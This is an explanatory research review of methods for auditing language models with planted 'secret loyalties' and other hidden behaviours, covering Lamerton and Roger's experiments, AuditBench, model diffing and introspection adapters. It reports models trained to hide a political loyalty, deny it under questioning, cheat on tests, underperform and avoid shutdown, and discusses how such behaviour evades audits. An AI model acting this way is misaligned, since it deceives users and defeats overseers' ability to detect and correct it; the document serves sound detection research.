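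Lamerton and Roger tested for the loyalty using held-out conversations written by a different language model. In 200 conversations that met the activation condition, each tuned model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. In 200 that involved the same politician but didn't meet the condition, each model showed it at most 2.5% of the time. In another 100, where users with extreme views supported somebody else, no model showed it more than once. A language model judged all the conversations. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50, and its five errors were all false positives, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower.

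### Five levels of knowledge

The audits were black-box, so the auditors saw only the models' text and not their internal workings. Lamerton and Roger ran the audits at five levels of knowledge. The table gives the results for the three main models.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Loyalty found with prewritten prompts | Loyalty found in Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | None |
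| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | None |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | None |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 3–6% | Low |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 5–17% | 40–50% |

Auditors used five techniques in the prewritten prompts: asking the model about its loyalty, writing the start of its answer or of a supposedly private note, removing the chat format, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each model gave 150 answers at each level. A count of zero in 150 answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

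The scoring was too strict for someone who only wants a name. The instructions to the judge model required an answer to name the politician and describe both the activation condition and the behaviour. An answer that named the right politician but gave the wrong condition counted as a failure. The scoring was strict with good reason, since models under this kind of questioning often invent loyalties that nobody trained into them. Even with these instructions, only 71 of the 106 answers that the judge flagged were genuine.

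But invented loyalties are much less of a problem if the auditor also questions the base model. The auditor could ask both models a few thousand times whom they secretly serve and compare the names they give. Names that both models tend to invent would mostly cancel out, and a name that only the tuned model gave often would be worth testing. The zeros in the table don't show whether this would work.

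Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic, holds conversations with a model and adapts to its replies. Lamerton and Roger ran it 20 times for each model at each level. At the first three levels it never activated the loyalty, and it scored the tuned models about the same as their bases for concerning behaviour. In the earlier write-up's smaller tests, the base models scored at least as badly as the tuned ones at levels 1 and 2. Lamerton and Roger suggest that learning to refuse in similar situations had made the tuned models more benign. An auditor looking for the more harmful model in each pair could easily have picked the base model.

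Models that hadn't been trained to be loyal could also look loyal. At level 5, human readers found the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the tuned 1.5B model but in 70% of those with its base. The behaviour was helping a user with a request, and small models often help when they shouldn't. An auditor who saw only the tuned model's answers could therefore have taken them as evidence of loyalty, even though the base model showed the same behaviour more often.

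### Checking the politician's name

Lamerton and Roger did a name swap, repeating the level 5 Petri audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the prewritten prompts, the model showed the loyalty in 18% of answers for the real principal and 4–8% for the others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because each rate comes from only 50 answers. The real principal had nine positive answers and the closest alternative had four, and a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The held-out conversations are better evidence, because the 7B model's loyalty activated in 139 of 200 for its principal and none of 100 for other politicians. But those conversations were built around the known condition. When Petri was given the name but not the condition, swapping the politicians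 made no meaningful difference, because the loyalty activated too rarely even for the right one. A swap that makes no difference therefore doesn't rule out a candidate unless the auditor has some reason to think the prompts met the condition.

Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor could try every combination of principal and condition, but this would be too expensive. Testing 2,000 candidates under ten possible conditions, with 20 Petri conversations per combination, would take 400,000 conversations. A shortlist of 20 names would cut that to 4,000, so a ranking would help a great deal even if it often put the principal only fifteenth.

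### What 1,000 prompts would catch

None of these audits used a log-odds, keyword or topic comparison, so we can only infer what their results mean for those methods. That inference starts with how often a sample would show the loyalty at all.

Let $q$ be the share of prompts that meet the activation condition and $r$ the probability that the model activates when one does. The chance of at least one activation in $n$ prompts is

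$$1-(1-qr)^n$$

Lamerton and Roger's models give $r\approx0.7$. Few ordinary users want help with political violence, so suppose that one prompt in 10,000 meets the condition. A sample of 1,000 prompts then has about a 7% chance of containing at least one activation. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 43,000 prompts. As Goodfire points out, standard evaluations often miss rare behaviours.

Even these figures are optimistic. The 70% rate is for whole conversations, in which the user's messages could escalate over many turns. A conversation counted if it contained even one loyal reply. The loyalty would probably activate less often in a single reply to a single prompt.

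A word count also needs far more than one activation to detect the loyalty. At 200 words per response, 43,000 prompts produce 8.6 million words from each model. If the base model mentions the politician 30 times per million words, that makes 258 mentions. The tuned model would activate about three times, and if each activation added three mentions, its total would be 267. The log-odds score would be about 0.4, which is indistinguishable from chance. At the same rates, reaching a score of 3.0 would take about 2.5 million prompts.

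The true score could be even lower, because a user who wants to help the politician will normally name him, and the base model's refusal may then mention him as often as the tuned model's encouragement does. The two replies would differ mostly in words of refusal and encouragement, so a list of those words would not include his name. A topic model would have the same problem, and three replies in 43,000 are also too few to form a topic.

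The politician's name is in the prompts, so an auditor could have a language model read each pair of replies and pick out the prompts where the base refused and the tuned model helped. Three such prompts, all from supporters of the same politician, would be a much better lead than a score of 0.4. The auditor should read these cases one by one before grouping them.

The auditor can do better by raising the share of prompts that meet the condition. Suppose the auditor suspects that the loyalty involves political extremism but has no particular politician in mind. The auditor could run ten test conversations about each of 100 politicians, or 1,000 in all. At the rates from the held-out conversations, the ten about the principal would produce about seven activations, and the other 990 would produce at most about ten, spread over 99 names. If the principal's rate fell to the 50% that Petri achieved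 with the 7B model, the principal would still easily have the most activations. The auditor should run the same conversations on the base model too, because without that comparison a small model that helps everybody would make all 100 politicians look suspect.

Lamerton and Roger's level 3 auditors knew the condition and still found nothing. But 20 Petri conversations can cover only a few politicians, and most of the auditors' prewritten prompts asked about a loyalty instead of creating the situation that activates it. Their result is better evidence that small audits can miss a loyalty than that knowing the condition is useless. The larger difficulty is guessing the condition. If a model favoured its principal only when reviewing code or screening job applicants, 1,000 conversations about politics would not reveal it.

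### What a KL divergence of 0.0043 shows

Because of the sampling problem, comparing the models' probabilities directly is appealing. The 7B model's KL divergence from its base is easy to detect, even though it is only 0.0043 nats per token on WildChat conversations. Lamerton and Roger present this small figure as confirmation that the model still behaves like its base on harmless requests.

Suppose that the base model writes some text and the auditor computes the probability that each model gives to every token. Adding up $\log(P/Q)$ over the tokens gives the strength of the evidence that the base wrote the text and the tuned model didn't. On average, each token adds the KL divergence. Evidence of 100 to 1 corresponds to $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats, so it takes about

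$$\frac{4.6}{0.0043}\approx 1{,}100\text{ tokens}$$

That is about four responses of 200 words. The total varies a lot between samples, and roughly one in fifteen samples of this length would point to the wrong model, but a few thousand more tokens would make that error very unlikely. An auditor with both sets of probabilities can therefore show with very little text that the two models behave differently.

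That evidence doesn't necessarily identify the principal. The loyalty is inactive in ordinary conversations, so the difference probably comes mostly from side effects, like the shorter answers Kempf and colleagues found. Even if some conversations met the condition that activates the loyalty, they would hardly affect the average. If the models differed by a full nat per token in one reply out of 10,000, that would add 0.0001 nats, about a fortieth of the total. Diff Mining would also need text that meets the condition.

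Lamerton and Roger's other models gave no sign that a larger KL divergence made the loyalty easier to find, though the audits were small. They trained three more 7B models with the planted examples diluted in ordinary conversations. The divergence of these models was about five times as large, at 0.021 to 0.024 nats, so about 200 tokens would give the same 100-to-1 evidence. Yet the models were harder to catch. When the auditor knew the politician's name, no technique with prewritten prompts succeeded more than 3.3% of the time, although the models still activated in 55.5% to 64.5% of the held-out conversations that met the condition.

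### A loyalty that spread to similar politicians

Training can also produce a broader loyalty than anyone intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this makes narrow loyalties hard to plant reliably, because nobody can yet predict which trained habits will spread to other subjects. Its example is a loyalty to Kim Jong Un that is meant to appear only in conversations about topics such as the Korean peninsula and nuclear policy.

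Lamerton and Roger have some evidence for this. They trained another 7B model without the counterexamples that taught the main models to refuse when the condition or the politician was wrong. It activated in 77% of the conversations that met the condition, but also in 19% of those where the user supported a different politician. That rate varied by politician. It was 9 of 17 for one and 0 of 11 for another, and it was highest for politicians who resembled the principal politically. These counts are small. The judge was also least reliable on these conversations, so the overall rate may be closer to 13% than 19%.

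A loyalty that spreads would be easier for an auditor to notice because it would show up in more samples, and several politicians from the same camp at the top of a list would suggest where to look. But it would also make the exact name harder to establish. With ten test conversations for each politician, someone who activates the model 53% of the time would tie with or beat the real principal, who activates it 77% of the time, in nearly one comparison in five.

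The model also activated in 39% of conversations where the user held extreme views against the principal. Lamerton and Roger conclude that it had learned to respond to extreme content about him, whether or not the content helped him. He would still appear near the top of a ranking of names. A test of whom the model favours could give confusing results, because the model encourages both his supporters and his enemies.

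The main models with counterexamples stayed narrow, so this spread isn't inevitable. The broader loyalty was no easier to find with the prewritten prompts, which still revealed nothing at the first three levels. Once the auditor knew the name, 5.3% of answers revealed the loyalty. The prompts were questions about the model itself, so the number of politicians who could activate the loyalty may not have mattered.

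### Reading the training data

A model's developer can examine its training data, which an outside auditor usually can't. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from each of several training datasets and asked it to rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The instructions did not mention loyalties or politicians.

| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
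|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

One planted conversation is enough to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason for training data to include an assistant giving practical guidance for political violence. A reader who opens the flagged conversation sees whom the user wants to help and how the assistant responds. That single document reveals the principal's name and much of the activation condition, neither of which the audits of the finished model found.

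A smaller planted share would make the search harder. In each set, the monitor gave the top rating to about 40% of the planted conversations expected in the sample and about 2% of the ordinary ones. If only 100 of 100,000 training conversations were planted, the same rates would give the top rating to about 40 planted conversations and roughly 2,000 ordinary ones. A human reviewer would have to open about 50 of these top-rated conversations to find a planted one.

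Word counts could shorten that search. If the politician appears in one ordinary conversation in 1,000, about two of the 2,000 false alarms would mention him, as would all 40 planted conversations. His name would then be more common in the flagged conversations than in the rest, by far more than chance would explain. This is easier than comparing the models' outputs, because every planted conversation contains the behaviour, with no activation condition to hide it. Lamerton and Roger did not try this, but the task is close to the one keyword discovery was designed for.

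The method depends on the planted examples looking suspicious. These were blatant, and installing the loyalty took far more of them than installing a simple trigger phrase, so a monitor had more to find. Lamerton and Roger warn that someone could design training data to get past a monitor, as in the experiments where a model picked up a love of cats from lists of numbers. A loyalty that consists of slightly warmer coverage of Norland might also get past, since no single paragraph would look suspicious.

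*AI Integrity* (2026), which covers defences against secret loyalties, considers black-box tests inadequate and recommends combining data audits with tests of a model's internal workings. It also recommends that developers run automated tests at every checkpoint. A developer who keeps those checkpoints would also have the right base model for a sample contrast.

### The nearest things to a direct test

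No published experiment appears to have used log-odds, keyness, keyword discovery or topic models to compare a secretly loyal model's text with text from its base model, and reported where the undisclosed principal ranked. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research programme on secret loyalties, still lists stress-testing detection methods as future work.

The materials for a direct test exist. Alamerton's *sl-organism-a-7b*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct of the same name that may have a secret loyalty. Participants in a detection challenge had to determine whether it had one and, if so, describe it. The page gives no clues beyond the name of the base model, but an auditor could use that to collect samples from both models today.

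*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* reports how one participant investigated that model at a hackathon in July 2026. The model answered direct questions only with denials. When the participant gave it identical business and legal scenarios with different company names, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and excused market concentration in the other. Many ordinary models also treat companies differently when only the name changes. The post doesn't identify a principal or report a comparison with the base model.

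Other small projects from the hackathon suggest that some kinds of loyalty are much easier to detect than others. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 released ten 1.5B models that slant their answers towards a state, company, executive, politician or ideology. The best black-box detection rates ranged from 0.2 for two of the states to 0.8 for one company. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2, so each may rest on as few as five attempts.

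*LoyalLens* (2vane) examined internal activations instead. A simple classifier perfectly distinguished a loyal model from a control, even on prompts that never mentioned the fictional principal. But the control's training data differed by only about 120 tokens, so almost nothing besides the loyalty could differ between the models, and a real auditor has no such control. The classifier also had to be trained separately for each principal, and what it learned for one did not transfer to another, so it could test a named candidate but not identify an unknown one.

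Two projects outside the hackathon had a similar limit. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), auditors had to work out which of two models had received harmful training. Some methods were right every time on image classifiers when given hints, and the methods that worked on language models also needed hints about the kind of behaviour to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a suspect model on 450 blatant examples of a behaviour while changing only a small part of its weights. Models that already had the behaviour in a narrow, hidden form were quicker than controls to learn to show it broadly. This worked for all five behaviours tested, including laziness and avoiding shutdown, but none was a loyalty. To test a model for loyalty to Norland this way, an auditor would first have to write 450 examples of favouring Norland.

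A comparison with the base is most likely to work on a broad loyalty. Teachafy's *qwen2.5-3b-secret-loyalty-aws* describes a hackathon model that favours Amazon's cloud service, AWS. When asked which cloud provider a new company should choose, the base model gives a balanced answer, while the tuned model leans towards AWS. The page gives no detection rates, but a few hundred questions about cloud computing should make a loyalty like this easy to find, because AWS would appear in many of the answers. General prompts would be less useful, since perhaps two or three in 1,000 would raise the subject.

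## AuditBench: from evidence to a correct answer

An auditor can have good evidence of a hidden behaviour and still fail to work out what the behaviour is. AuditBench tests both steps by having an AI agent investigate each model and then describe the behaviour planted in it. One of the 14 behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues call Secret Loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In another, Contextual Optimism, the model favours researchers from Anthropic by giving them only positive feedback, while treating everyone else normally.

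### Demonstrations and documents

All the models play PRISM-4, a fictional company's assistant. Half were trained to imitate demonstrations of their behaviour. For each behaviour, another language model demonstrated it in 3,000 conversations designed around it and 3,000 that began with ordinary requests.

The other half were trained on invented documents, 40,000 per behaviour, that describe researchers noticing the behaviour in PRISM-4. The instructions for planning these documents called for facts that stated the behaviour outright. A document-trained model's training data therefore includes many descriptions of its intended behaviour, while a demonstration-trained model's data contains only examples.

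This difference was already visible when Sheshadri and colleagues asked the models about themselves. The document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and the demonstration-trained ones on about 9%. Further training then taught both kinds not to confess. The weaker version trained the models to imitate answers from which another model had removed any confession. The stronger version, which used KTO, also gave them confessions as examples to avoid. Two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of hiding it make four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

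### What helped the agent

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Share of investigations that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
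| Batches of varied text completions | 58.0% |
| Batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with prewritten openings | 51.6% |

In the three best tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 different inputs, the software runs the audited model on all of them, and the agent receives the whole batch. For text completions, the inputs are openings such as "INTERNAL MEMO:", which the audited model continues without the chat format.

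Using text completions, the agent reached the right answer in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. The four groups of models are equal in size, so the overall figure of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% for the demonstration-trained models. The likely reason for the gap is that a document-trained model asked to continue a memo can write something like the documents it learned from, including their account of the behaviour, while a demonstration-trained model has no such text to reproduce.

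The demonstration-trained models with the stronger training against confession were hardest to audit. Average success across all tools was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone hiding a loyalty would have little reason to train a model on documents announcing it, so these results are probably the better guide to a real audit.

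The method of implanting should affect word counts too. If an auditor compared raw text completions from a document-trained model and its base, "PRISM-4" would probably be the most overrepresented term, followed by words describing the behaviour. With a demonstration-trained model, the auditor would have to choose prompts on which the model shows the behaviour. For Secret Loyalty that means policy questions, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary prompting often failed to elicit it. Flattery was much easier to elicit because it appears in nearly every response.

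Two features of the benchmark make the results better than they would be in practice. Secret Loyalty was one of six behaviours that the researchers used to develop their tools, so they tuned settings such as steering strength partly on models with this loyalty. The agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it was not penalised for wrong guesses. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would report a principal for a model that had none.

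### Finding the trigger in the user's messages

Contextual Optimism depends on who the user is, so it tests whether an auditor can discover the condition that activates a behaviour. The agent rarely identified it by chatting, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 investigations of one demonstration-trained model and in 15 of 16 investigations of its document-trained counterpart.

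This technique would combine well with a sample contrast. An auditor could have the tuned model and its base each write 1,000 user messages and then rank the words. "Anthropic" should stand out, and the same list might also reveal the activation condition, because users who meet it would appear more often.

Having a model write the users' messages won't always work. Lamerton and Roger also tried it and found nothing until they knew the politician's name. Developers often train a model only on the assistant's replies, which may explain this result, because a model that never learned to predict the users' messages is less likely to reproduce them.

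### Why evidence goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the agent, or made it less successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

The first is that the agent didn't use good tools enough. In two-thirds of the investigations where it could request text completions one at a time, it never requested any. With this one-at-a-time version, it succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained models whose behaviour the batches reliably revealed. It also used prewritten openings badly, often starting the model's answer with words that the model would probably have written anyway. The batch tools avoided this by doing the work automatically. An auditor comparing word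 frequencies should likewise have software produce a separate list for every group of prompts, instead of deciding each time whether to run another comparison.

The second is that noisy tools misled the agent. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them. In half of these investigations, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. The agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations by chatting, but in only 37 of 64 with the summaries. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have. If a badly aimed edit to the model put "Albania" at the top of a word list, the list could waste an auditor's time in the same way.

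The third is that the agent often saw the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

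Checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of one, which fits Lamerton and Roger's better results when the auditor knew the principal.

### A principal at rank 40

Suppose an auditor compares the two models' answers to policy questions and lists the 100 words that the tuned model overuses most. The principal, Norland, is fortieth on the list. Someone who already knows the principal would call this a success, but an agent with ten guesses might use them all on higher-ranked words.

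AuditBench has a filter that would help here. The sparse autoencoder's raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so a language model first discarded features that represented punctuation, sentence structure or an assistant's usual habits, and kept those that represented particular countries, organisations, people and subjects. If an auditor applied similar instructions to the word list and only four of the 39 words above Norland were names, Norland would move up to fifth, well within ten guesses. The instructions don't include a suspect's name, so they don't favour any country.

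The researchers then applied a second filter, keeping a group of features only if they formed a coherent theme. An auditor should probably skip this step, because it could remove a principal's name if that name is the only word of its kind on the list.

The principal is even harder to recognise if the tuned model never names it. A model that favours Russia might overuse "escalation", "expansion" and "buffer" when it discusses European security. A reader who knew the answer would see the connection immediately, but another reader might conclude that the model had become more cautious about war.

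For this reason, a test of a word-ranking method should include readers who don't know the principal. AuditBench has both kinds of test. In one, a judge that knows the behaviour decides whether a tool's output is useful evidence. In the other, a model that doesn't know the behaviour makes ten guesses from the output alone. An auditor could run the second kind on a word list by asking several language models to name ten possible principals each, and use a list made from two samples of the base model's text as a control.

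### Comparing AuditBench models with their base

The AuditBench tools examine the tuned model by itself, but the researchers also compared three of the models with the base to look for side effects. They had found that about 11% of the pairs in the stronger training against confession mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The worst-affected model added an invented user message to 66.3% of its responses in one test. A comparison of word frequencies would have picked this up long before any planted behaviour. The researchers corrected the data and retrained the models before making the three-model comparison, which used the methods of Kempf and colleagues and of Minder and colleagues. The invented messages were gone, but the models still made up facts about PRISM-4 and sometimes wandered off the subject.

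*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces two methods that use the base model to find the planted behaviour. The first works on the weights. For each weight matrix $W$, the change made by fine-tuning can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

$$W_{\text{tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each pattern responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds to one direction in its output, $u_i$. Its strength is $\sigma_i$. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the method keeps only the first. Adding that pattern to the base model's weights would give a model with only the strongest part of the change.

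This method did substantially better than earlier ones on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on demonstration-trained models. The first result is some evidence that a planted behaviour can account for most of what fine-tuning changes. But the AuditBench models were trained with LoRA, which limits the change in each matrix to a small number of patterns. In a broader fine-tune, the strongest pattern might well be a new style, with the loyalty in one of the patterns the method discards.

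The second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies the difference between the tuned model's logits and those of a reference model, much as Goodfire's method does. It did about as well as the first method. It can work without the base model by using a reference with a safety prompt. That would help an outside auditor who cannot get the right checkpoint, but a safety prompt may do little to suppress a mild preference for one country, and the subtraction will remove any preference that the tuned model and the reference share.

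Another comparison measures how easily each model learns. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests this on seven AuditBench models and their base, Qwen3-14B. The researchers trained each pair on 200 examples related to, but different from, the hidden behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. The AuditBench models learned these related behaviours more readily than the base, most clearly when training could change only 10–20% of the small added matrices. An auditor might therefore be able to detect favouritism towards Norland with examples about a different country. However, Secret Loyalty was not among the seven behaviours, and the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

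### Training models to describe themselves

Another approach is to make the tuned model report what it has learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, to make any of these copies describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base and ask what is unusual about it.

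With the adapter, the AuditBench agent identified 59% of the behaviours, against 53% with the next-best tool. In the corrected AuditBench results, the agent scored 58.0% with text completions, so the adapter's lead may be about one point. The adapter's answers were right at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models. On the model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, it revealed 16, about as many as Diff Mining's tokens pointed to. The adapter stated these beliefs in sentences, so nobody had to infer them from words like "Kotlin".

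An adapter can sometimes reveal a behaviour that the base model already has, which a sample contrast cannot. Shenoy and colleagues tested this on two AuditBench models with different behaviours, training a separate adapter for each with that model as the base. The models then described their behaviours in 8% and 10% of their answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the behaviours only after training the adapter.

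But the adapter can also produce false reports. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that had learned to underperform and 15.8% from models that had not. It can also miss what triggers a behavior. On nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher, it often reported the compliance but never mentioned the cipher, which had appeared by name only in the users' messages. It could miss a principal named only by users for the same reason.
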